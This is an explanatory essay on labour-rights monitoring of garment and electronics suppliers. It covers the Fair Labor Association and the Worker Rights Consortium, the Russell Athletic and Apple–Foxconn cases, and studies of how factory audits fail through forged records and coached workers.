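The universities also needed somebody to check the factories. The Clinton administration had brought clothing companies, unions and human-rights groups together in August 1996 to write a common standard. They could not agree on a living wage, or on whether a working week of 48 hours or one of 60 made a factory a sweatshop. The unions walked out over the final plan of November 1998, which created the Fair Labor Association (FLA). Its first board had 14 members, only one from a university, and any three companies could block an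 important decision. Under the plan, companies would choose which factories inspectors visited and the FLA would keep the findings secret, though by 2005 it was publishing them.

In April 2000, USAS launched the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC), which had no companies on its board, as an alternative to the Fair Labor Association (FLA). The WRC's *Governance* page and the FLA's *Board of Directors* page show how far the two organizations have changed since.

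| | Worker Rights Consortium | Fair Labor Association |
|---|---|---|
| First board | 6 labour-rights advisers, 3 university administrators, 3 students | 14 members, 1 from a university; company veto |
| Present board | 6 from universities, 6 from USAS, 6 labour-rights experts | 6 from companies, 6 from universities, 6 from civil society, and a chair |
| Main funding | University fees and foundation grants | Company dues and university fees |
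| Typical work | Investigates workers' complaints | Assesses member companies and audits a sample of their factories |

The FLA depends on dues from the companies it judges, a conflict of interest that its critics have always stressed. But the WRC depends on universities, which also have something to lose because they earn royalties from the companies it investigates. The WRC takes foundation money too, including $500,000 for 2024 to 2026 listed on the Ford Foundation's *Worker Rights Consortium* grant page.

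Nike responded to the WRC by ending talks on a sponsorship deal with the University of Michigan worth an estimated $26 million and cancelling an equipment contract with Brown, according to Times Higher Education's *Nike pulls out of colleges* (2000). Knight withdrew an expected $30 million gift to the University of Oregon, where he had studied. He argued that the WRC excluded industry and served American unions that wanted manufacturing jobs back, and that no university could meet the WRC's living-wage standard for its own canteen staff. Several universities considered leaving the WRC, and Oregon's president promised a year-long review of its membership.

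Oregon was in an especially weak position. Knight was already giving $40,000 a year towards the president's salary and $1 million a year to a fund the president had founded for research into his children's rare disease, according to Pacific Standard's *The Secret Betrayal That Sealed Nike's Special Influence*. Few universities depended on one donor to that extent, but many had sponsorship contracts with Nike, so a university that threatened to drop Nike risked Nike dropping it first.

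### Russell Athletic in Honduras

Russell Athletic made university sweatshirts and belonged to Fruit of the Loom, then Honduras's largest private employer. Unlike Nike, Russell ran its own factories. In 2007 it fired 145 workers for organizing unions at two of them, Jerzees Choloma and Jerzees de Honduras. The Worker Rights Consortium (WRC) investigated, universities got involved, and Russell offered the workers their jobs back and about $150,000 in back pay, according to *Factory*, the WRC's 2009 summary of the case.

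Russell closed Jerzees Choloma in March 2008. The WRC found no persuasive evidence that the union was the reason, and the workers could transfer to the other plant. In October 2008, days after pay talks with the union broke down, Russell announced that it would also close Jerzees de Honduras, which had 1,200 workers. The WRC concluded that hostility to the union was a significant part of the motive for this second closure. Its finding is more credible because it had not blamed the first closure on the union's presence.

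The University of Michigan ended its contract on 23 February 2009. Its labour-standards committee concluded that Russell had ignored nearly all the steps it had agreed to after the 2007 firings, according to Michigan in the World's *Ending the Business of Injustice*. Other universities followed through the year, but accounts differ on how many:

- Gantz, in *Huge Anti-Sweatshop Victory for Activists—And Hondurans*, quotes the New York Times, which named seven universities and counted 89 others that had ended or suspended licences, 96 in all.
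- The WRC's Worker Rights Consortium background page gives more than 100 that cut their ties.
- The Law of Work, a Canadian labour-law blog, also gives more than 100, but includes those that only threatened to.

About 96 is therefore the safest figure, and it includes suspensions. Some of the licences brought Russell more than $1 million in sales each.

Students also knocked on Warren Buffett's door, because his company owned Fruit of the Loom, and campaigners approached retailers and investors. Talks with the union began only after the FLA, the rival body backed by companies, put Russell under special review in June 2009. So the FLA seems to have contributed to the outcome along with the universities.

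On 14 November 2009 Russell and the union signed an agreement. The company promised to open a new unionized factory, offer jobs to all 1,200 workers and compensate them. At its seven other Honduran plants it would let union organizers in, stay neutral when workers organized, and let an outside party resolve disputes. The agreement was legally binding, and the two sides oversaw it jointly (Chua 2025, *Fruit of the Loom Transformed Workers' Rights in Honduras*). On 1 December the WRC's director, Nova, told universities in *Russell Athletic* (2009) that the company again complied with their codes. This was risky because the factory had not yet reopened, and universities that renewed their licences would lose their leverage.

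The gamble succeeded for some years. The new plant, Jerzees Nuevo Día ("New Day"), opened in January 2010, and the union signed a collective agreement in May 2011. Workers later organized six of the company's seven Honduran plants, with more than 7,000 employees at the peak.

The campaign overcame the free-rider problem that discourages brands from punishing a shared supplier. Losing one university's licence was minor for Russell, but about a hundred universities acted on the same investigation within a year. Russell also owned the factory, which helped because the company that lost the licences could rehire the workers itself.

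### Contractors' factories and public buyers

A case the following year showed that universities could also influence a brand that did not own the factories. Two Honduran contractors that sewed clothes for Nike had closed without paying all the severance they owed, and Nike at first refused to pay it. Students took up the workers' case, the University of Wisconsin ended its Nike licence, and in July 2010 Nike agreed to put about $1.5 million into a relief fund for the workers. The settlement did not oblige Nike to pay if another contractor closed owing severance. The Nation's *Pressured by Students, Nike Agrees to Help Workers in Honduras* describes the settlement as a sequel to the Russell boycott. That boycott must have made the students' threat more believable.

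Georgetown University won a less tangible concession from Nike. After the WRC and the FLA had both reported violations at Hansae, a large Nike supplier in Vietnam, students held a sit-in in December 2016 and the university let its Nike contract lapse. In August 2017 Nike agreed to give the WRC access to its factories, which made violations easier to detect but did not by itself remedy them.

European public bodies have tried a similar approach with computers, as buyers rather than licensors. Electronics Watch, a Dutch-based monitoring organization, works for universities, cities and regional authorities that pay it a fee and write its labour conditions into their purchasing contracts. Contractors must help identify the factories and press them to fix problems, and local groups interview workers away from the plant. In its best-known case, Cal-Comp, an electronics manufacturer in Thailand,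 agreed in 2019 to compensate thousands of migrant workers, mainly from Myanmar, for fees that recruiters had charged them.

Computer brands and their industry association were also pressing Cal-Comp, so Electronics Watch can claim only part of the credit for that result. Its members face two obstacles that American universities did not. They usually buy from a reseller, so both the reseller and the brand stand between them and the factory. EU procurement law also requires contract conditions to relate to the goods being bought, so a city can set terms for how its own laptops are made but not for a company's general conduct. Joint monitoring at least lets members share the cost of investigators in Thailand, which no single town could afford.

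### The campaigns that failed

People remember Nike and Russell because those companies gave in to pressure. If historians write mainly about the few campaigns that succeed, case histories will show pressure followed by change even if pressure seldom works. Greenhouse (2009), in *Labor Fight Ends in Win for Students*, wrote that the student movement had won "not many victories" in more than a decade of trying before Russell.

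The largest failure was the Designated Suppliers Program, which USAS and the WRC proposed in 2005. It would have required licensees to buy university clothing from approved factories that paid a living wage and respected unions, to pay those factories enough to cover the wages, and to commit to longer-term orders. The program closely resembled the jobbers' agreements in New York, and it addressed the low prices paid to factories, which ordinary codes ignored. Dozens of universities endorsed it.

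The program never started. Many universities worried that setting terms for a whole market might break competition law, but legal doubt can't have been the only obstacle, because the program did not go ahead even after the US Justice Department told the WRC in December 2011 that it did not intend to challenge it. A more likely obstacle is that university clothing was a small part of most factories' output. A factory cannot easily pay its workers a living wage for the hours they spend on university orders and the minimum wage for the rest. The approved factories would have needed to work mostly for universities, and brands would have had to rearrange their supply chains around a small market.

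Campaigns for a living wage generally had little success. The American Prospect reported in 1999 that no company had committed to paying one, and Nike left the subject out of both its 1998 pledges and its 2005 report. Pay in Indonesia did rise, but campaigners never won a contractual right to a living wage. They had more success in getting companies to disclose factory addresses, use safer glue and provide back pay, which cost less or only had to be done once.

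Some abuses never became campaigns. Publicity depended at least as much on who told the story and which brand was involved as on how badly workers had suffered. In May 1993 a fire at the Kader toy factory near Bangkok killed at least 188 workers, and Bullert found almost no coverage in the mainstream American press. In 1997 a New York businessman, Thuyen Nguyen, mailed journalists a report on physical abuse in Nike's Vietnamese factories and got no reply until Global Exchange's publicists rewrote his press release. Reporters then turned out in large numbers.

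The successful cases are still some evidence, despite selection. Russell reopened a plant under a new name for the same 1,200 people the universities had demanded it rehire, and it is hard to think of a commercial reason for doing that, so pressure can work. Estimating how often it works would require a list of all the campaigns, including the ones nobody wrote about.

### Nike and the university codes in 2025 and 2026

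Fruit of the Loom began closing its unionized Honduran garment plants in 2016. It shut Jerzees Nuevo Día in April 2025 and scheduled its last unionized garment factory in Honduras to close by the end of June. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Fruit of the Loom accused of union-busting as unionised factories face closure* reports that more than 3,000 workers are affected. According to the Worker Rights Consortium's *A Leading Garment Brand Exits the High Road*, the company has eliminated 90% of the unionized jobs that followed the 2009 agreement.

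Fruit of the Loom (2025) blamed falling demand in the United States, denied moving the work to Asia or to outside contractors, and pointed out that two of its three remaining Honduran sites would have union contracts. Those two are a textile mill with about 600 workers and a distribution centre with fewer than 100. The third, a sewing plant, has no union. The WRC has not formally examined whether the unions were a reason for the closures. Other companies were also leaving, which lends some support to the commercial explanation. The Maquila Solidarity Network's *Factory closures in Central America devastate garment workers and unions* records that Hanesbrands had closed its last wholly owned Honduran factories by the end of 2025. The oversight committee set up in 2009 was still mediating between Fruit of the Loom and the union in April 2025, but the agreement could not guarantee the workers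 orders.

The university codes remain in force, but fewer institutions are now affiliated with the WRC. It had 186 affiliates in 2010, and its *Affiliate Institutions* page now lists 146. Students also seem less prominent. Six university representatives attended the April 2025 board meeting in person and one USAS board member joined by video, according to the Worker Rights Consortium's minutes (2025). A month earlier, the board had discussed how cuts to US government grants were weakening the overseas labour groups it works with, according to the Worker Rights Consortium's *Board Meeting Minutes 3.14.2025* (2025). The FLA was still growing, and its *FLA welcomes new company members at July 2025 board meeting* (2025) names two new corporate members.

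Investigations still recover money for workers. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Communications to Affiliate Colleges and Universities* lists $12 million in back pay at 19 factories that make university goods in its headlines. Nike was still among the companies under scrutiny 33 years after the Harper's article. By May 2025 the consortium had sent universities a notice about Nike's plan to compensate workers at Hong Seng, a Thai supplier, in a pay dispute that dated from the 2020 pandemic.

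## Apple and Foxconn

Foxconn, formally Hon Hai Precision Industry, is a Taiwanese company that assembles most of Apple's phones. In 2012 it employed about 1.2 million people in China and also worked for Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard, Dell and Nokia. Journalists, campaigners and inspectors have reported long hours in its factories since 2006, and Apple has promised more than once to shorten the hours.

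### Exposure from 2006 to 2012

In 2006, British newspapers described labour violations at Apple's suppliers. Apple audited a Foxconn factory and found that more than a third of the workers exceeded the 60-hour weekly limit in Apple's code of conduct. Employees worked more than six days in a row about a quarter of the time. Apple promised to fix the violations and hired Verité, an outside auditor, to inspect its assembly plants, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Fair Labor Association report leaves big questions about change at Apple/Foxconn* (2012). The institute is a Washington think tank partly funded by unions.

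At least 14 young Foxconn workers killed themselves in 2010. The report *military management in Foxconn* (2010) lists the cases by name. The first five workers on the list fell from buildings between 8 January and 23 March. All were under 30, and one was 17. In a workforce of about a million, some suicides would occur in any year, so the number alone does not show that the factories were to blame.

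Students and Scholars Against Corporate Misbehaviour (SACOM), a Hong Kong group that first campaigned against Disney's toy suppliers, based its case on interviews with workers. They described military-style training, a "Voluntary Overtime Pledge" they had to sign, and "confession letters" they had to read aloud to colleagues. The Maquila Solidarity Network's *Analysis of Fair Labor Association (FLA) investigative report on labour practices* (2012) summarizes these interviews. In 2011 SACOM published a report and a video about Foxconn's new plant in Chengdu, where an explosion of aluminium dust killed at least three workers that year. Four months after the report came out, Apple had still not replied, according to SACOM's *Apple iSlave Behind iPhone*.

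The New York Times ran a front-page article about the factories in late January 2012, and within days more than 200,000 people had signed petitions. *Beyond Foxconn*, by the New York campaign group China Labor Watch, credits this pressure with making Apple call in the Fair Labor Association (FLA), the monitoring body that had grown out of the Nike era. But Apple had already joined the FLA by 17 January, when the law professor Larry Catá Backer wrote about it on his blog, so the article and petitions can't explain why it joined. Two years of earlier campaigning might. The article and petitions may well explain why the FLA was inside Foxconn's factories by 13 February.

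In March 2012 the radio programme This American Life retracted an episode about Foxconn because its narrator, the performer Mike Daisey, had invented key parts of it, including a meeting with underage workers. The case against Foxconn did not depend on Daisey, but the retraction made independent figures more valuable.

### The 2012 investigation

Assessors from the Fair Labor Association (FLA) spent more than 3,000 hours in three factories, two in Shenzhen (Guanlan and Longhua) and one in Chengdu, in Sichuan province. They read a year of payroll and time records, inspected the workshops and interviewed workers and managers. Over three weeks, they also gave randomly chosen workers an anonymous survey of 72 questions, mostly on computers and iPads, in classrooms of up to 240 people. The FLA's *SCOPE Workforce Perception and Satisfaction Report* lists 35,166 valid responses, and another 543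 employees took part in discussion groups.

Published accounts disagree about how many people worked there. *Illegal overtime on Apple assembly line* (Svensson, 2012), an Associated Press report, gives 178,000. The FLA's survey report gives 288,800 employees on Apple lines. Foxconn supplied the second figure, but it is better documented, with a breakdown into six business units that add up to the total. By that count, the FLA surveyed about one worker in eight.

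The FLA put its sampling error at 0.7 percentage points, but other errors were probably larger. Workers answered the survey on their employer's premises, which may have made them cautious. Chengdu, the newest and worst-paid site, had 28% of the workforce but supplied 47% of the answers, and the combined averages do not correct for this. Weighting the sites by size would raise average monthly pay from 2,537 yuan to about 2,650.

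Workers reported averaging 56 hours a week over the previous three months, and 61 hours in their busiest week. Nearly half had at some point worked 11 or more days without a day off. Chinese law allows 40 regular hours a week and 36 hours of overtime a month, or about 49 hours a week. Apple's limit of 60 hours a week, which the FLA shared, permits roughly 80 hours of overtime a month, so a factory could comply with Apple's code while breaking Chinese law. Payroll records at Chengdu showed that a quarter of the workforce exceeded even the 60-hour limit in June 2011, and more than half exceeded the legal limit on overtime in July.

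Only 18% of the workers thought their hours were too long, and 34% wanted to work more. But 64% said their pay did not cover their basic needs, which is probably why many wanted more hours. Those who worked 52 hours or less a week were slightly more content than those who worked longer.

The FLA found no child labour or forced labour, and Foxconn paid more than the legal minimum wage, but it underpaid overtime. According to the FLA's explanation, reprinted in Backer (2012), *Fair Labor Association Investigation Report on Apple Inc.'s Foxconn Supplier Labor Practices*, Foxconn paid for unscheduled overtime in blocks of 30 minutes, so 29 extra minutes earned nothing and 58 minutes earned half an hour's pay. The rule could affect about 14% of the workforce, such as mechanics and quality inspectors. Many others attended unpaid meetings before or after their shifts.

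The assessors found blocked exits, faulty protective equipment and missing permits, and Foxconn repaired many of these faults before the FLA published its findings in March. Foxconn had been recording an accident only if it stopped work, so its own accident figures are close to useless. About 43% of surveyed workers said they had experienced or seen an accident at their factory, and at Chengdu more than half did. The assessors also found that managers dominated the union. At Guanlan, managers held 40 of the 42 seats on the union committee and had nominated the two workers who held the others.

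Foxconn agreed to cut the working week to 60 hours immediately and to the legal limit by 1 July 2013, while protecting workers' pay. It also agreed to pay overtime in 15-minute blocks and to let workers elect their representatives without interference. The Fair Labor Association (FLA) also announced that Apple and Foxconn would compensate workers for past unpaid overtime.

SACOM objected that the FLA had left out harsh management and forced internships, according to GoodElectronics' *Apple Concedes Problems in Supply Chain*. The Maquila Solidarity Network noted that much of the plan relied on verbs such as "review" and "enhance", which are easy commitments to meet. It also pointed out that the plan did not specify what Apple would do about its prices, order volumes and deadlines.

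### The verifications

Assessors returned between 25 June and 6 July 2012, and the Fair Labor Association's *Foxconn Verification Status Report* (2012) counted all 195 actions then due as complete. The Economic Policy Institute's *Polishing Apple* argued that Foxconn had achieved this partly through token changes. At Longhua, for example, the FLA gave Foxconn full credit for raising the number of workers on a 32-member union committee from two to "at least three".

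The institute also criticized the new 15-minute rule for overtime. Under it, a worker who stays 25 minutes late six days a week still loses about 50 hours' pay a year. But the FLA had recommended the rule in March, so Foxconn was complying with a flawed plan.

The complaint about back pay is stronger. The August report did not mention the promise to repay workers, and when the Worker Rights Consortium asked about it, the FLA replied that no workers would receive back pay. The FLA explained that Foxconn had kept no records of the unpaid meetings, and that FLA assessors had found no individual worker who had lost money under the 30-minute rule. The institute answered that investigators can estimate such losses from workers' testimony, and that workers should not lose back pay because Foxconn kept bad records.

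The visit also made Foxconn look better because it took place in June and early July, a slow season. In September, as the factories built the iPhone 5, SACOM found that workers on some production lines at Foxconn's Zhengzhou plant worked 100 hours of overtime a month, and many got one day off in 13. The Shanghai Daily reported that students from Huai'an, whose classes had stopped, had to work 12-hour days at a local Foxconn plant. Neither plant was among the three that the FLA had inspected, so these reports do not disprove its findings, but they count against its suggestion that the reforms could benefit all 1.2 million Foxconn employees.

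By the final visit, in October and November 2013, Foxconn had completed 356 of 360 actions, or 98.9%, according to iPhone in Canada's *Fair Labor Association Publishes Final Report on Apple’s Foxconn Facilities* (2013). The four unfinished actions all concerned working hours, and Foxconn had not kept its July 2013 promise. The Economic Policy Institute's *Apple Fails to Deliver on Key Labor Rights Promises* takes these figures from the FLA's own report:

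| Factory | Workers over the legal limit on hours, March to October 2013 |
|---|---|
| Longhua | 67% on average |
| Guanlan | 56% on average |
| Chengdu | Almost none from March to June, then 78% to 84% from July to October |

The FLA's scoring counted revising a policy document as much as complying with the legal limit on hours, so Foxconn could score 98.9% while most of its workers were over the limit. The final report also left out back pay and the promise to protect wages as hours fell. The FLA published nothing on Quanta and Pegatron, two other suppliers that Apple had said would be inspected.

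Hours did fall, though. The factories other than Guanlan now kept to Apple's limit of 60 hours a week, which a quarter of Chengdu's workforce had exceeded in June 2011. Guanlan exceeded it in seven weeks of the period. Chengdu also met the stricter legal limit for four months, but stopped in July, the month of the deadline, when suppliers were preparing for Apple's autumn launches.

### A supplier that Apple could not easily replace

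Apple could not replace Foxconn as easily as a clothing brand can move its next T-shirt order to another factory with similar sewing machines. It would have needed a company that could recruit, house and train well over 100,000 people before its next launch. In July 2010 the research firm iSuppli expected Foxconn to take half of the world market for contract electronics manufacturing the following year. The obvious alternative was Pegatron, Apple's second-largest supplier. But in July 2013 China Labor Watch reported that Pegatron was violating 17 commitments in Apple's code, so moving orders there would have hurt Foxconn without doing much for workers.

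The threat to cancel orders was therefore weak. But Foxconn's size also helped campaigners, since one decision at its headquarters could change conditions for a million people. Foxconn needed Apple too, so Apple could have offered to pay it more for phones made within legal working hours.

Shortening the work week without cutting weekly pay would have cost little. A factory that cuts a 60-hour week to 49 hours needs about 22% more workers for the same output, so its wage bill rises by 22% if each worker's weekly pay stays the same. Svensson cites an estimate that Apple paid $8 for the assembly of an iPhone 4S, which it sold to phone companies for about $600. Even if wages made up the whole $8, the increase would have been less than $2 a phone, plus the cost of recruiting and housing the extra workers. The plan of March 2012 did not require Apple to pay any of this, which the Economic Policy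 Institute considered the first sign of trouble.

### Launch schedules and overtime

Apple usually releases new phones in September and wants millions of them within weeks, so Foxconn needs far more labour in late summer than in spring. It hires temporary workers and lengthens the working week.

The Fair Labor Association traced the overtime at Chengdu to causes including short lead times, late orders, late components, rework on high-precision parts, high staff turnover, and "insufficient oversight by the buyer". Apple controls some of these causes directly. If it changes an order in August but keeps the September launch date, the factory has to make up the lost time, and overtime is the quickest way. Foxconn then has to choose between breaking Apple's limit on hours and missing Apple's delivery date. Inspecting the factory can't remove that conflict, because Apple sets both requirements.

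Apple began tracking working hours every week across its supply chain. It reported that 89% of half a million workers had stayed within 60 hours a week in February 2012, while factories were increasing production of a new iPad. Their average was 48 hours, well below the 56 that workers reported in the FLA's survey. Apple can use tracking to find where factories break the limit, but tracking does not give those factories more time to fill orders.

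### iPhone plants from 2019 to 2025

In 2019 China Labor Watch reported that dispatch workers (temporary staff hired through labour agencies) made up about half of the workforce at Zhengzhou. Chinese law sets a maximum of 10%. Apple investigated and admitted that the share "exceeded our standards", according to Fortune (2019).

In 2025, China Labor Watch again sent in investigators, who worked on the lines making the iPhone 17 and interviewed 102 workers. Its report *Apple’s Dependence on China in Its Supply Chain* (2025) compares the results with those from 2019.

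| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch workers | 50% to 55% of the workforce | Still over 50% |
| Peak-season overtime (legal limit: 36 hours a month) | 100 to 130 hours a month | 76 to 84 hours; over 130 for some |
| Underage workers | Some found | None found |
| Usual monthly pay with overtime | About 3,000 yuan | About 3,000 yuan |
| Training before starting work | Mostly a formality | Still superficial, with some falsified records |

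A campaign group's 102 interviews are a small and probably unrepresentative sample of a plant with 150,000 to 200,000 workers, but Apple's own inquiry had already confirmed the finding on dispatch workers in 2019. China Labor Watch rates overtime as unchanged. That seems a little harsh given its own figures, though it found that hours returned to their 2019 level in August. The 2025 overtime range is close to the 80 hours a month that Foxconn promised in 2012 to reduce to 36, and is about what Apple's 60-hour weekly limit allows. In practice, Apple's code rather than the law seems to set the limit on overtime, and some workers exceed even the code's limit.

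Foxconn's joining bonuses rise before product launches. Agencies offered dispatch workers no bonus in June 2025, 4,800 yuan in early July and 9,800 yuan in August. Workers on this scheme receive the bonus only after 90 consecutive days, with no partial payment if they leave sooner, which keeps them on the line through the busiest months. With the bonus, their pay is among the highest in Chinese manufacturing, so the unchanged 3,000 yuan understates what some of them earn.

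The training records are an example of compliance on paper. New workers had one day of training but signed attendance sheets for two more days that never took place, and Foxconn gave them printed answers to copy for a safety test. The investigators also saw Apple employees in the workshop several times. Apple can hardly have missed the reliance on agency workers, which it had already admitted once, so better detection alone would probably not have changed much.

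Apple replied that it was "firmly committed" to high standards (Welch, 2025, *Foxconn Workers Faced Tough Conditions During Rush to Make iPhone 17*, Bloomberg). China Labor Watch partly blamed "unstable orders" for the pressure on workers, much as the FLA had blamed late orders 13 years earlier.

More than 1,000 dispatch workers protested in 2020 at Chengdu, one of the three factories in the FLA's investigation, to demand three months of unpaid subsidies and bonuses, according to China Labor Watch's *Investigation Of An Apple Supplier* (2023). The report also alleged further illegal practices at the plant. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Foxconn non-response to China Labor Watch's allegations of illegal labour practices* records that Foxconn did not respond to those allegations.

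Apple's suppliers now make many of its iPhones in India. In December 2021, after food poisoning in workers' dormitories put more than 150 women in hospital, Apple placed Foxconn's plant near Chennai on probation, and production stopped for several weeks. The plant had about 17,000 workers, roughly a tenth as many as Zhengzhou, so Apple could wait for it to reopen. In June 2024 Reuters reported that Foxconn's recruiters there had been rejecting married women for assembly jobs. Foxconn denied discriminating, and both companies said they had acted on hiring lapses found in 2022.

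## What the inspection records show

Case histories such as Foxconn's cover a handful of factories, but brands and auditing firms hold inspection records on thousands. Since the early 2000s, a few of these companies have let researchers analyse their records. The studies mostly find that violations persist through years of auditing, and that factories improve when something besides the auditing changes. But the figures depend partly on how the auditors worked, and factory managers often tried to mislead them.

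### Nike's scores and grades

By the mid-2000s Nike was buying from more than 800 factories in 51 countries, and had about 90 staff checking them against its code of conduct. It gave its records to researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) used them to test whether these checks improved conditions.

Nike measured compliance in two ways. Its most thorough inspection, introduced in 2002, took about 48 hours of work over several days. Nike's own specialists announced the visit in advance, checked more than 80 items covering hiring, pay and the treatment of workers, and gave the factory a score out of 100. A local compliance manager also gave each factory a letter grade from A to D, using everything Nike knew from its audits and visits.

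The 575 factories that went through the long inspection averaged 65 out of 100 the first time, with scores ranging from about 20 to 90. Factories in the Americas averaged 77, and those in South Asia, which Nike defined to include Indonesia, averaged 58.

Conditions improved by one measure and worsened by the other. When Nike's specialists inspected 117 factories a second time, their average score rose from 64 to 70. But among 763 factories that received at least two letter grades, 36% ended with a lower grade than they started with, 22% ended with a higher one, and 42% ended with the same one.

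Locke and colleagues suggest that factories were learning to pass the long, document-heavy inspection by preparing their paperwork and perhaps coaching workers. Local managers saw the factory floor more often and were harder to fool. Some of Nike's compliance staff gave the researchers the same explanation. But Nike had also become more demanding over those years, so a manager might have given a C in 2005 to a factory that would have earned a B in 2002. The grades are therefore weak evidence that conditions deteriorated, but fairly good evidence that several years of monitoring produced no large improvement.

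The researchers then looked for features that went with a high first score:

- Factories scored higher in countries with a stronger rule of law, as measured by an international index. The index alone accounted for 9% of the variation in scores.
- Small factories scored higher than large ones.
- Each additional visit by Nike staff went with a gain of about half a point. This held even when the researchers left out visits by compliance staff and counted only those by production and quality specialists.
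- Factories that sold more of their output to Nike scored lower. A factory working only for Nike scored about nine points below one that sold Nike almost nothing, or about half that once the researchers allowed for region.

The last result counts against the theory that a brand has more influence over a factory when it buys more of the output. Locke and colleagues propose that brands buying from the same factory may share information informally and act together. But brands don't always coordinate well. Some codes specify exactly where a fire extinguisher must hang, and suppliers described moving their extinguishers depending on which brand's auditor was coming.

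These comparisons are between factories at one moment, so they can't show what made any factory improve. Production staff may visit well-run factories more often because those factories get the more complicated orders. The finding on the rule of law has more support. *Codes in Context*, a separate study of many brands' suppliers by Toffel, Short and Ouellet, found that factories complied more with brands' codes in countries with protective labour laws and a free press. Private regulation seems to work best where the state already protects workers to some degree, although brands adopted it largely for countries where the state did not.

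### Who inspects and who pays

A factory's record also depends on which auditors visit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, carried out between 2004 and 2009 by one of the world's largest social-auditing firms. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The paper compares audits of the same factory by different teams, so fixed differences between factories don't affect the comparison. The firm assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending its strictest people to the worst factories.

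| Feature of the audit | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The team is all women, instead of all men | 0.35 more |
| The team includes men and women, instead of all men | Nearly 0.5 more |
| The best-trained member has taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
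| The visit is unannounced | 0.2 more, which could be chance |
| It is the factory's fourth audit, instead of its first | 2.8 fewer |

Auditors with more years at the firm also recorded more violations, although each extra year added less than the one before. A graduate degree made no clear difference. Short and colleagues suggest that women, who make up most of the workforce in many of these factories, speak more openly to female auditors.

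The paymaster effect supports the theory that auditors favour whoever pays them, but it is smaller than the theory might suggest. An 8% reduction in recorded violations would not make a dangerous factory look safe on paper. However, the comparison is with audits that brands paid for, and brands may not want bad news either. Nobody had an independent count of violations, so the 8% gap could exist even if both kinds of audit missed about half of them.

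The fall of 2.8 violations by the fourth audit is much larger than any effect of the auditors' characteristics. Factories may have fixed what the first auditors found, or managers may have learned what auditors look for, as Nike's staff suspected. Either would lower the auditing firm's count.

The result for unannounced visits is surprising, since a factory with no warning has less time to hide things. Perhaps factories that expect surprise visits keep a second set of books ready all year. The estimate is also imprecise. Announced visits usually gave the factory several weeks' notice, which it could have used to fix real faults.

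### Forged records and coached workers

The largest body of evidence on forged inspection records comes from Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labour-relations scholar at Cornell University, and his colleagues. They spent two years persuading companies to share their data, and signed agreements not to name them. *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*, the team's summary in The Conversation, reports that about 45% of 40,458 audits over seven years rested on falsified or unreliable information.

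China and India supplied 31,652 of those audits, and more than half of these contained untrustworthy information. In the 11 other countries the proportion must have been under 30%, which is still high. Clothing factories did slightly better than the full sample. The Toronto Star's *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers’ plight ‘worse than ever’* reports that 41% of audits at clothing factories between 2011 and 2017 contained untrustworthy information.

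The errors made factories look better than they were. According to The Conversation, the unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much higher compliance with wage law than the reliable ones. A brand that averages all its audit results will therefore overestimate how well its suppliers behave. The team also found that one auditing firm reached very different verdicts on a single supplier in the same period, so some of the inconsistency comes from the auditors.

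Some factories hire consultancies to help them deceive auditors. Several auditors told Human Rights Watch that these consultancies coach workers and managers on their answers and help produce fake documents. In *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?*, a review of Kuruvilla's book, Riles (2021) describes coaches in China who help factories pass audits even when conditions fall short of the code.

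Auditors can be just as easily misled about who works in a factory. *Hidden Harm* (2021), a report by Transparentem, which investigates clothing suppliers, relied on workers' accounts. At almost all the sites it covered in India and Myanmar, workers said that adolescents hid on the premises or stayed away on the employer's orders during audits. An auditor can therefore check every worker present and still miss child labour. Investigators may choose sites where they already suspect abuse, so these cases don't show how often factories hide workers. Transparentem also found evidence that recruiters or employers at some factories in Malaysia had tried to conceal the excessive fees that foreign workers paid to get their jobs.

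Auditors who suspect a forgery often have little power to pursue it, as AsiaGlobal Online points out. Most audit results stay confidential, so outsiders can rarely compare them with what workers say.

Forgery weakens any claim that factories have improved on audit measures, but some conditions may still have improved. Riles reports Kuruvilla's finding that factory wages rose over time and were consistently above the legal minimum, though below what workers would need to live on. Wages tend to rise in growing economies even without audits, so this evidence alone doesn't show that private regulation raised them.

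Kuruvilla and colleagues tested whether factories with more exposure to a brand's auditing programme comply better, as they should if auditing drives improvement. They studied the Chinese suppliers of a clothing company and a home-products retailer. Factories that had higher audit scores, sold more of their production to the brand, or had supplied it for longer did not have fewer violations on wages, hours, overtime pay or social-security contributions. Audit scores that don't predict compliance give a brand almost no help in choosing between factories.

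### Teaching factories to produce differently

Better working conditions seemed to be associated with the involvement of Nike's production staff, but not of its compliance staff. A later study, also based on Nike's records, tested whether changing how a factory operates would improve how it treats its workers.

Nike wanted its clothing suppliers to adopt lean manufacturing, a system Toyota developed for making cars. In an ordinary garment factory, sewing, ironing and packing happen in separate places, with piles of half-finished clothes waiting between them. A lean factory joins at least some of those steps into one line and keeps the piles small. Workers check their own output instead of leaving faults for a checker at the end, and they signal for help when something goes wrong. From 2009, suppliers sent managers to a training centre in Sri Lanka for eight weeks and paid tuition fees. Nike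 then visited their factories to certify each converted line.

*Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke, 2017) followed about 300 factories in 11 developing countries from 2009 to 2013. About a fifth of them adopted lean manufacturing, at different times. The researchers compared the change in each adopter's labor grades with the change over the same period at factories that had not adopted it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of fixed advantages such as a better location or a more capable owner.

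Nike graded labour standards separately from health, safety and the environment. Adopting lean manufacturing raised a factory's labour grade by 0.29 of a letter on average and cut the chance of a failing grade, a C or D, by 15 percentage points. That is a substantial improvement, since about 41% of the grades at factories without lean lines were failing. A C for labour might mean that more than a tenth of employees worked between 60 and 72 hours a week, and a D might mean forced labour or false records. The best predictors of a factory's labour grade were whether it calculated wages accurately and whether it gave workers one day off in seven.

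The health and safety grade barely changed. Distelhorst and colleagues had proposed two ways lean manufacturing might help. Better-organized managers might find it easier to meet every kind of standard, in which case safety should have improved too. Or managers might treat workers better to keep them after training them in new skills. The results favour the second explanation, since pay and hours matter greatly to workers deciding whether to quit. But safety may also have lagged because meeting a standard can require new wiring or another staircase, which takes longer to provide than a day off.

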